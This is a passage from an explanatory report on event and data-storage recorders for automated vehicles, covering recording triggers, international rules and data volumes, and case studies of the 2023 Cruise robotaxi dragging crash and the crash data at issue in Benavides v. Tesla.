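To capture near misses, a recorder needs a trigger that doesn't depend on impact. One option is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 8 metres a second has 1.5 seconds left. The recorder could save its data whenever this time fell below a set value. It would then capture a last-moment stop for a pedestrian, but again only if the system had detected that person.

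More sensitive triggers may also fill a recorder's memory with ordinary hard braking, leaving no room for the crash. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, reports that the international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA object to several existing truck triggers. They call these triggers unreliable signs of a crash, and they consider the one for sudden deceleration too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep detailed data for several months.

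### What the rules require

Rules for recorders differ in what they protect and in how much data they make recorders save. Older rules cover the mechanics of a crash, and newer rules also cover the driving system.

| Rule | What the recorder saves | How much | Who can get the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule for EDRs (Part 563) | Speed, braking, crash forces, seat belts, airbags | 5 seconds before the crash, twice a second | The vehicle's owner; others with consent, a court order or a legal exception |
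| UN Regulation No. 160 for EDRs | Similar data, without location, driver, date or time | 5 seconds before the crash, with speed twice a second | Left to national law |
| UN Regulation No. 157 for automated lane keeping (DSSAD) | Time-stamped entries, such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions | At least 2,500 entries, timed to the second | Left to national law |
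| UN Regulation No. 185 for ADS (DSSAD) | Time-stamped entries, plus vehicle movements, sensor information and images around a trigger | In the April 2026 draft, images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | Authorised parties, through an interface that follows a public standard |
| Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act | Thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, software status, weather and commands from outside | On specified occasions, including accidents and near misses | The federal motor transport authority, and people who need the data for a claim after an accident |

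China has its own mandatory standard for DSSADs, GB 44497-2024, which took effect at the start of 2026. It covers how the device records data, how the data can be read out, and how the device resists tampering and survives a crash.

The American rule sets a standard for EDRs but does not require cars to have one. NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, proposed in *Event Data Recorders* (2022) to extend the record before a crash to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second, and adopted the change in December 2024. Uber's car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a recorder with a five-second window would have missed that moment even if it had saved the driving system's labels. The labels then switched several times in about a second, and a recorder taking two samples a second would have captured only two or three of them.

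But a longer window does not add new kinds of data. In *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders*, the NTSB welcomed the longer record and the higher sampling rate but said the proposal was not enough to fully understand crashes involving driver assistance. Twenty seconds of speed and braking data would show that a car did not slow down, but not what it had detected.

The UN's rule for EDRs, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, protects privacy by excluding the vehicle identification number, position, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes changes for vehicles that an ADS can drive, which would keep these exclusions and extend the one for drivers to any user. Yet 99 percent of the Molly survey's respondents wanted the time and place of the collision. An investigator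 who already has the damaged car can do without these data, but they are the most useful data when nobody knows which car hit Molly.

The DSSAD was originally meant to show who or what was driving. In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, Doherty (2021) set out a wider aim on behalf of the UN working group she co-chaired, which was to provide data that could help "establish the cause of any crash". Regulation No. 157, the first to use a DSSAD, required too little data for that. The required entries could show that lane keeping was on and that the system detected a collision, but nothing about a girl in the road. Balcombe had made this complaint in 2020. The working group also disagreed about what the data should be for. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, some experts wanted it to show how the system performed, while others also wanted to use it to reconstruct crashes and determine liability.

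OICA complained, in a report on GlobalAutoRegs, that Regulation No. 157 also had no common requirements for making the data available or retrieving them, and that some countries wanted location added. Under draft guidance for the new regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be readily available through a standard electronic interface, whether they are on the vehicle or elsewhere. A user should also be able to see on the vehicle's display when the system was on or off, within the limits of data protection law.

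Germany's section 1g comes closest to what the survey's respondents wanted, at least for the circumstances of a crash. It requires the vehicle's keeper to store data after accidents and near misses, unplanned swerves, interventions by the remote supervisor and disruptions to the service. But the required data doesn't include the objects that the software detected, so the record could show where the car was and how it braked without showing whether it had classified Molly as a human.

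### The 2026 dispute over intervals and objects

The working group had to decide what data a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) would save under Regulation No. 185, which also requires manufacturers to undergo audits and report on vehicles in service. CLEPA and OICA represented the companies that would have to build the recorders, and the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK jointly opposed their position.

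The two sides had already exchanged papers on a time-to-collision trigger in autumn 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA circulated a position paper on 31 October, and the Commission filed a proposal on 5 November to define and apply the trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists other papers. On 27 January 2026, the Commission and the three governments proposed amendments to the draft UN regulation and the draft worldwide technical regulation on ADS. The industry bodies filed their own amendments two days later, then commented on 3 February on recording intervals, the stretches of time around a trigger that a recorder must save.

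On 4 February the governments and the Commission submitted revised wording on "detected objects" and on how precise each kind of data had to be. The group agreed on a text on intervals the same day. According to its notes, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), it also approved definitions for detected objects and the recording parameters.

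Whether a DSSAD is any use to Molly's family could depend on how "detected object" is defined. Uber's system detected Herzberg but left her out of its plans for more than four seconds. During that time, a recorder would have included her if it saved every object the software was tracking, but not if it saved only those affecting the car's planned path. Recorded positions also need to be precise, because an investigator cannot tell from a rough one whether someone was at the kerb or already in the lane.

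The draft did not yet say whether recorders must save images. A correction dated 16 April, published by UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations, required them to do so from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The images matter because if the software failed to detect Molly, she would be missing from its list of objects, but a camera might still show her. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) listed further changes to the data-recording specifications before the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the regulation in June.

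*DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's announcement of a talk in Stuttgart on 25 June, described the necessary camera resolution as still under active debate. If a rule required an image but set no minimum resolution, an image too coarse to show a child at night would comply. The group had also postponed near misses to a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it decided at its March meeting that the concepts and their contribution to safety needed to be clarified first.

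The argument over sampling rates was about the next version of the ordinary EDR rule. In March the group chose ten samples a second over two. Industry had objected that the higher rate would be a burden to implement, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. By June negotiators had again marked the rates as not agreed, according to notes on GlobalAutoRegs. In September, Germany's road research institute BASt argued for at least ten samples a second for yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis. The higher rate would cut the uncertainty about when something happened from 500 milliseconds to 100, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 metres in 500 milliseconds and less than 2 metres in 100.

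That next version would also trigger recording when a vehicle's system calls for automatic emergency braking, which would capture some near misses. But under the draft on GlobalAutoRegs, countries could not refuse recorders approved under earlier versions until September 2031.

### How much data continuous recording would produce

How much data a vehicle stores by recording all the time depends on what it records. Suppose, using round numbers that do not describe any particular car, that the software tracks 100 objects, needs 50 bytes to describe each one, and saves the list ten times a second. That makes 50,000 bytes a second, or 180 MB an hour. If the raw sensors produce 1 GB a second, an hour of raw data takes 3.6 TB, 20,000 times as much. A single 30-second raw clip takes 30 GB, more than 160 hours of the object log.

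The ITU group proposed a standard format for such a log. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) lists the data it would hold for each road user, including position, speed, acceleration, orientation, size, classification and the software's confidence in the object. An allowance of 50 bytes per object leaves about two bytes for each of the more than 20 numbers. Doubling it to 100 bytes would still keep the log well under half a gigabyte an hour.

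A middle course is to keep the object log continuously, along with the system's main decisions, and save raw clips around triggers. Suppose a car drives for ten hours a day and saves ten clips, and ignore the decisions, which would add little:

| What the car keeps | Data in a ten-hour day | Time to upload at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Object log only | 1.8 GB | About 2.5 minutes |
| Object log and ten raw clips | About 302 GB | Nearly 7 hours |
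| All raw data | 36 TB | About 33 days |

The middle course takes less than 1 percent of the space that all the raw data would need. Even so, uploading a day's clips from one car would take most of the night, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would add about 300 TB a day. An operator could reduce the volume of data by choosing shorter clips, compressing the images or uploading only the clips that somebody asks for.

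An investigator could use an object log to find out whether the software had detected Molly, when it did so and what it had labelled her. If the log included predicted paths and decisions, the investigator could also feed the same objects to the planning software and test whether the car braked for the reason given. But the log contains only the software's interpretation of the sensor readings. If no girl appears in it, the software may have missed her, or she may not have been there. Only raw data or images can settle that, and a car that saves them only when triggered may not have saved any in this case.

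One remedy is a longer rolling buffer. If a car held the last hour of raw data in 3.6 TB of memory, a person could have the data saved after an event. A passenger could still complain about a jolt in time if they did so before the end of a short ride. So could a police officer who reached Molly quickly and could tell operators to preserve their data. The operators could use position logs to work out which cars had passed her.

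An hour might be too short if nobody finds her until the evening. Compressed video could cover a much longer period. Eight cameras at 5 megabits a second each would produce 18 GB an hour, so a week of ten-hour days would take about 1.3 TB. The video might show the girl, but it would not let engineers reproduce everything the sensors fed to the software.

### Recording all the time, and the objections to it

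Winfield and Jirotka's "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, would run continuously, so it would capture even accidents that a trigger was not designed to detect. The recordings need not be kept permanently. An airliner's flight data recorder runs throughout every flight but only has to keep the last 25 hours. On the figures above, 25 hours of the object log would take 4.5 GB, and 25 hours of raw data 90 TB.

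The ITU group also wanted continuous data to help prevent crashes. In its October 2022 proposal, the driving software would publish its description of the road in the standard format, and separate assessment software, running in the car or on a remote computer, would check it for dangerous behaviour. The assessment software could flag a car that repeatedly passed too close to cyclists before the car injured one, which a crash recorder cannot do. But the group left to future work the difficult part, which is deciding how to measure danger and what thresholds to set. The assessment software would also rely on the driving software's list of objects, so it would miss any cyclist that the driving software had missed.

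Privacy is the most serious objection to continuous video. The cameras record people who have not agreed to ride in the car and may not know it is recording, and position logs reveal where passengers live, work and receive medical treatment. In its position paper, FIA Region I (2017), an association of motoring clubs, wanted any direct monitoring to happen only while the automation was on, and without cameras. The first limit achieves little for a car with no human driver, because the automation is on for nearly the whole trip. The ban on cameras would remove the images that the UN now requires.

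An object log is less intrusive because it records a pedestrian as a labelled moving shape, without a face. But whether it counts as personal data depends on who holds it. The European Commission's *EDR Stakeholder Meeting Summary, Brussels* (2021) reports that participants agreed crash-recorder data were not personal unless the person using them could link them to an individual. A robotaxi company can usually make that link through its booking records. It could reduce the risk by storing bookings separately from the log and combining them only for a documented request.

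American police have used warrants to obtain video from self-driving cars, including for crimes in which the cars played no part. A city with thousands of these cars could end up with a surveillance network that nobody decided to build. Short storage periods limit what the police can obtain, and lawmakers could restrict the use of recordings to questions about the car's own driving. But if another driver had hit Molly, footage from a passing robotaxi might be the only evidence, and that restriction would prevent the police from using it.

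American privacy protections do not fit an empty car well. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, which protects an ordinary driver from the manufacturer and the police. But a robotaxi's owner is normally the company whose conduct is in question, so Molly's family would need a court order or the company's consent to get the data. The dispute over the deletion and recovery of Tesla's crash data shows how hard it can be to get a record from a manufacturer.

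A large store of video and position data also attracts thieves, and a live feed from the car gives attackers another way in. Encryption and local storage reduce both risks, but they don't stop an operator from altering its own log. To detect that, a regulator could require the operator to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's file. If someone changed the file later, it would no longer match the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the passengers.

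Carmakers also worry about detailed records because other people will use them in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry's main association, supported adoption of the worldwide regulation but warned that DSSAD data, safety cases and incident reports would together create an "extensive evidentiary record". American courts give the parties to a lawsuit unusually broad access to each other's documents, and the association feared an unprecedented legal burden. It asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. The request has some merit, because engineers who expect a lawyer to quote their doubts may stop writing them down. The argument is much weaker for sensor data and automatic logs, which don't depend on engineers' willingness to record their doubts.

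The cost of the hardware is harder to judge. Chen and Hynd's project for the British government sorted possible DSSAD data into essential and merely useful elements, and tried to balance what investigators need against the burden on manufacturers. On the illustrative figures, cost is a good argument against keeping all raw data but a poor one against keeping an object log, since the log for a year of ten-hour days would take up less than 700 GB.

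How long a vehicle should keep its records depends on who may ask for an explanation and how long they might take to learn they have a reason to. A passenger notices a jolt immediately, but Molly's family might not learn for weeks that a self-driving car had been on that road. By then the car would have overwritten its raw buffer and its week of video, leaving the object log as the only record of whether the software had detected her.

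## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: when the operator decides what to tell

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise had footage from nine cameras ready within five hours. By the next morning, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, yet nobody from Cruise mentioned it when they briefed state and federal regulators that day.

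At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A Cruise car with nobody inside ran over her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings in January, along with a partly redacted analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

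### Why the car moved again

Exponent timed events from the moment the robotaxi touched the woman.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph while the robotaxi, one lane over, was doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when a braking command could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi began to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
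| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It registered a fault in its wheel rotation and began an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but instead it tried to pull over to the outermost lane.

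The car was already in the outermost lane, but its software did not accept the spot as a place to stop because the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put despite the first mistake. It finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, not because it had recognised a person underneath. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said that the car would otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet or a block looking for a place to pull over.

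The changing labels were central to the explanation of the Tempe crash, but according to Exponent they made no difference to what the Cruise car did after the impact, because its software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

Outsiders can follow this explanation but cannot check it. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, display software and engineers, and Cruise paid for the work. Stanford CIS (2024) objected to the heavy redactions and described Exponent as known for working with defendants. Exponent thought that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that it could have avoided her in several ways. The paper adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. This second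 criticism is stronger because waiting would have worked even with the same faulty perception.

### What Cruise knew, and when

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a recording to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. An operator later told Cruise that you could "see and hear the bumps". In San Francisco, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that Cruise's crisis team still had to work out for itself, hours later, that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

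That night, Cruise managers worked from a 14-second clip that ended before the car dragged the woman. The clip showed that the Nissan had hit her first. Early news stories blamed only Cruise, so correcting them became the priority. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was wrong.

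At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that, based on the remote assistance data, the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28 a.m., when it had uploaded everything else from the car. Staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. The leaders decided not to change the public statement because, as one person recalled, they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Communications staff kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon.

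### What each audience heard and saw

Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and then wait for questions, an approach its employees described as letting the video speak for itself. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing record deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the briefing, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. NHTSA did not ask about the car's movement, and Cruise did not bring it up.

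California has two regulators for robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service.

| Audience | What Cruise said on 3 October | What Cruise showed | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | The car stopped immediately | A 21-second clip that ended as the car reached the woman | A city politician told *Forbes*, which published it on 6 October |
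| NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging | The full video, with the end missing; Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA saw it in the file |
| DMV | Nothing about the dragging | Disputed; Cruise sent the full video on 13 October | Another agency told the DMV |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Nothing until they asked | The full video, without interruptions | They saw it and Cruise confirmed it |
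| CPUC | Nothing about the dragging | Nothing; Cruise sent the full video on 19 October | The video showed it |

According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the footage shown at the meeting ended with the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed no regulators, thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video and that a poor connection had kept the DMV from seeing the end. Either way, nobody told the DMV about the dragging, and employees repeated a remark attributed to a colleague that "we dodged a bullet".

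There is a similar dispute in the CPUC's case, where a Cruise employee said he had offered to show the commission's analyst the video, and the analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. Another analyst requested information, including video, on 5 October and received it two weeks later, according to *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (Dilgassa, 2023). Cruise's written reply mentioned the car's attempt to pull over but not the woman underneath it.

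Cruise also had to file written reports with NHTSA. It filed the first at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about two and a half hours after its engineers had shown managers a chart of the car's second movement. A paralegal who said he knew nothing of the dragging wrote the draft. One of the later edits changed the Nissan "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. Before the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition, and the paralegal reported that there were no updates. Only the third report, on 3 November, mentioned "pulling the individual forward", which Cruise added after GM pressed for it. A recall notice filed the day before gave the cause, which was that the car had mistaken the crash for a side collision.

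This delay also affected safety. At midday on 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding the cars, so cars with the same fault kept driving for three more weeks. The DMV could not weigh that risk for itself until it knew about the dragging.

### The penalties

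On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds.

CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days without a full account. Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that Cruise had settled for that amount.

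NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and placed it under extra oversight for at least two years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The three payments total about $2.1 million. The suspension probably cost Cruise more, since it ended the driverless service in California and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce that December.

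The findings on intent are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. In its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. But in its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Because the prosecution was deferred, no trial tested the evidence for that intent.

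### Three remedies, tested on the facts

NHTSA's standing order on crash reports already set fixed deadlines, and Cruise met them. But its first report, filed 17 hours after the crash, left out the most important fact. The deadline was still useful because the order required "post-crash details", so NHTSA could prove the omission by comparing the report with the video, and prosecutors could base a charge on it.

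The two state agencies got less information. The CPUC received its first written account on 19 October. The DMV had a collision form with space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars running under a testing permit, and this car was running under a deployment permit. The DMV, which had the power to suspend the permits, therefore had no compulsory description of what the car had done.

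A duty to volunteer material facts would have covered Cruise's silence in the meetings. Deciding what was material would not have been difficult, given Fenrick's view that morning. On 16 October, a California Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to tell officials things they had not asked about. But some of the people who briefed officials said they didn't know about the dragging, including Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, who said he was still unaware of it when he left the DMV meeting. A duty that applied only to individuals would excuse them, so the duty would have to fall on the company, cover whatever its staff had found out, and require it to correct earlier statements. Britain backs such a duty with criminal offences for withholding safety information.

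Enforcing the duty is harder, because a regulator that isn't told a fact needs another way to discover it, such as direct access to the raw log. If the agencies could have downloaded the full video at 2:14 a.m., neither Wood's connection nor Cruise's choice of clip would have mattered. The police might have secured the data that night by impounding the car, but they let Cruise take it away in return for a copy of the 14-second clip.

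Even with access to the video, viewers can miss things. Cruise's head of global government affairs said she first noticed the second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. The video also shows that the car moved but not why. The tracked position, the collision type and the map label explained the movement, but Exponent could interpret them only after days of inspection with help from Cruise's engineers. An operator can still choose what to hand over. When the DMV asked for nine camera views, Cruise first showed it six, citing technical problems, and left out the low front cameras that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly.

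A duty of candour and access to the log would have been more effective together than either alone. The company would have had to tell regulators which seconds to watch, and regulators could have used the log to catch it if it kept quiet.

### Whether penalties encourage silence

Early accounts of a crash are bound to have gaps. Ziniti (2024), in *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident*, defends the company by arguing that it is very hard to establish the facts in a crisis and communicate them clearly, and much easier to write memos afterwards. That fairly describes the first night. The line drafted at 12:16 a.m. was an honest mistake, and a regulator who punished it would teach companies to say nothing until their lawyers had finished their review.

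Cruise had also begun calling officials about three hours after the crash. When NHTSA told the company that it would investigate, Cruise's staff prepared a complaint saying they had briefed the agency within hours, provided the video and offered more information, which nobody had requested. Another operator might conclude that volunteering a briefing only brings trouble.

By the time Cruise filed its first report, however, it knew that the car had dragged the woman. It could not yet fully explain why, but it could have reported the dragging and said that it was still investigating the cause. The authorities penalised Cruise for leaving out what it knew and for how long it took to correct the omission. The CPUC's fine grew by $7,500 a day, so an earlier correction would have reduced it, although that daily amount is small for a company backed by GM. Prosecutors also counted Cruise's own investigation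 and its cooperation in its favour.

A rule could protect honest errors that a company corrects within, say, 48 hours of discovering them, and punish a missing report more heavily than a mistaken one. Staying silent would then be riskier than reporting. This does not work as well for voluntary briefings, because a cautious company can decline to give them. The DMV's order relied partly on an omission from a briefing that followed Cruise's own call.

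### What California requires now

The CPUC changed its rules first, with its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Operators must send collision reports to the commission and NHTSA at the same time, within one day of any collision, according to the announcement of the decision (CPUC, 2024). They must also report incidents trip by trip, including citations and times when a car gets stuck or stops.

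The DMV followed with new regulations on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the department first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The rules expand collision reporting and require manufacturers to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Inside Global Tech notes that the exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Some provisions applied immediately, and Autonomous Vehicle International reported that others would take effect over the following months.

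The DMV can also ask questions between reports. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes "Preliminary Information Notices", which require a manufacturer to submit information about traffic violations, risky behaviour or other issues. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operating weather, which are milder penalties than the suspension it imposed on Cruise.

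Under these rules, the CPUC would have had a written report of the San Francisco crash within a day instead of on 19 October. But if Cruise had sent the CPUC the same text it sent NHTSA, that report would not have mentioned the dragging either.

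## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data in the manufacturer's hands

Benavides v. Tesla concerns Autopilot, a driver assistance system, so the driver was still responsible for watching the road. The case matters for self-driving vehicles because it shows how people get an explanation through a court when the manufacturer holds the data. Unlike Cruise's regulators, who could suspend its permits, a bereaved family has to ask the company it is suing for the evidence.

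On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple who had parked it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

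In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert but no stated cause.

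Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). She let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn of its dangers. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for 33 percent, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million*, 2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

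In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supported Tesla in a July filing, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026).

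### The file Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs its data into a compressed file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can then use the data to produce an "augmented video" of what the car saw, processed and commanded.

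The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the crash data and this video in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found footage from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not make the video because the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

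The car held another copy. The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the lawyers obtained them in August 2024, more than five years after the crash. Both sides inspected them that October. Tesla retrieved more log data but still no snapshot, so the plaintiffs gave the data to their own experts.

One was a hacker called greentheonly, known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), he searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Marking a file for deletion usually leaves its contents recoverable until new data overwrites them. After he found the data, Tesla admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

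The two sides still disagree about what happened to the copy in the car. An accident reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). A Tesla software engineer could not explain how the Autopilot data had been permanently deleted or moved (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*).

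Tesla says it made an honest mistake. It says it searched for both index numbers, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car had sent nothing. It argued that it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods that the plaintiffs' consultant used. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted.

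The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file, trying to destroy it and persuading a highway patrol investigator not to ask for it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused in April 2025, finding too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot and video. She found that the delay had not damaged their case because they had the evidence three months before the trial.

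This was fair to Tesla on the evidence she had, but it gives manufacturers a weak incentive to search carefully. Once lawyers recover a missing file, they can no longer argue that its absence harmed their case, but if they never recover it, they may be unable to show that it existed. The company would also hold the evidence of who had moved or deleted a file on its servers.

In a different Florida lawsuit, a judge did find that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" towards two disclosure orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025, four days before the sanctions hearing and nearly two years after the first order. The finding gives courts a reason to check a manufacturer's assurance that no more records exist, although it does not prove that Tesla acted deliberately in the Benavides case.

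Tesla can be quick to release data that support its account. After a Model Y killed two people in the Chinese city of Chaozhou in November 2022, the company said within days that the driver had never pressed the brake. *Believe me! Why tesla's recent alleged malfunction further highlights the need* (2023) argues that Tesla should not settle such questions alone, because it has an obvious conflict of interest. A brake pedal record is simpler than the Autopilot snapshot in the Florida case, but in both cases outsiders initially had to rely on Tesla's account of what its data contained. Fortune (2018) reported that even the NTSB needed the company's help to decode a car's data that year.

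### What the recovered data could prove

The plaintiffs said the log data showed that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in just under four seconds. By a rough estimate, hard braking on a dry road would stop it in less than 200 feet, so the car had room to stop if braking began promptly. The hacker also used the recovered data to make an annotated video that showed the system plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

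The snapshot is evidence of what the car detected, but it does not by itself prove that the design was defective. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could brake automatically for an object off the road and outside its lane, and that none of the most advanced models it tested could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. It also stressed that his foot was on the accelerator. The snapshot could not show whether the car performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which are the tests under Florida law. It also could not show the state of the art when the car was made, which jurors must consider as well.

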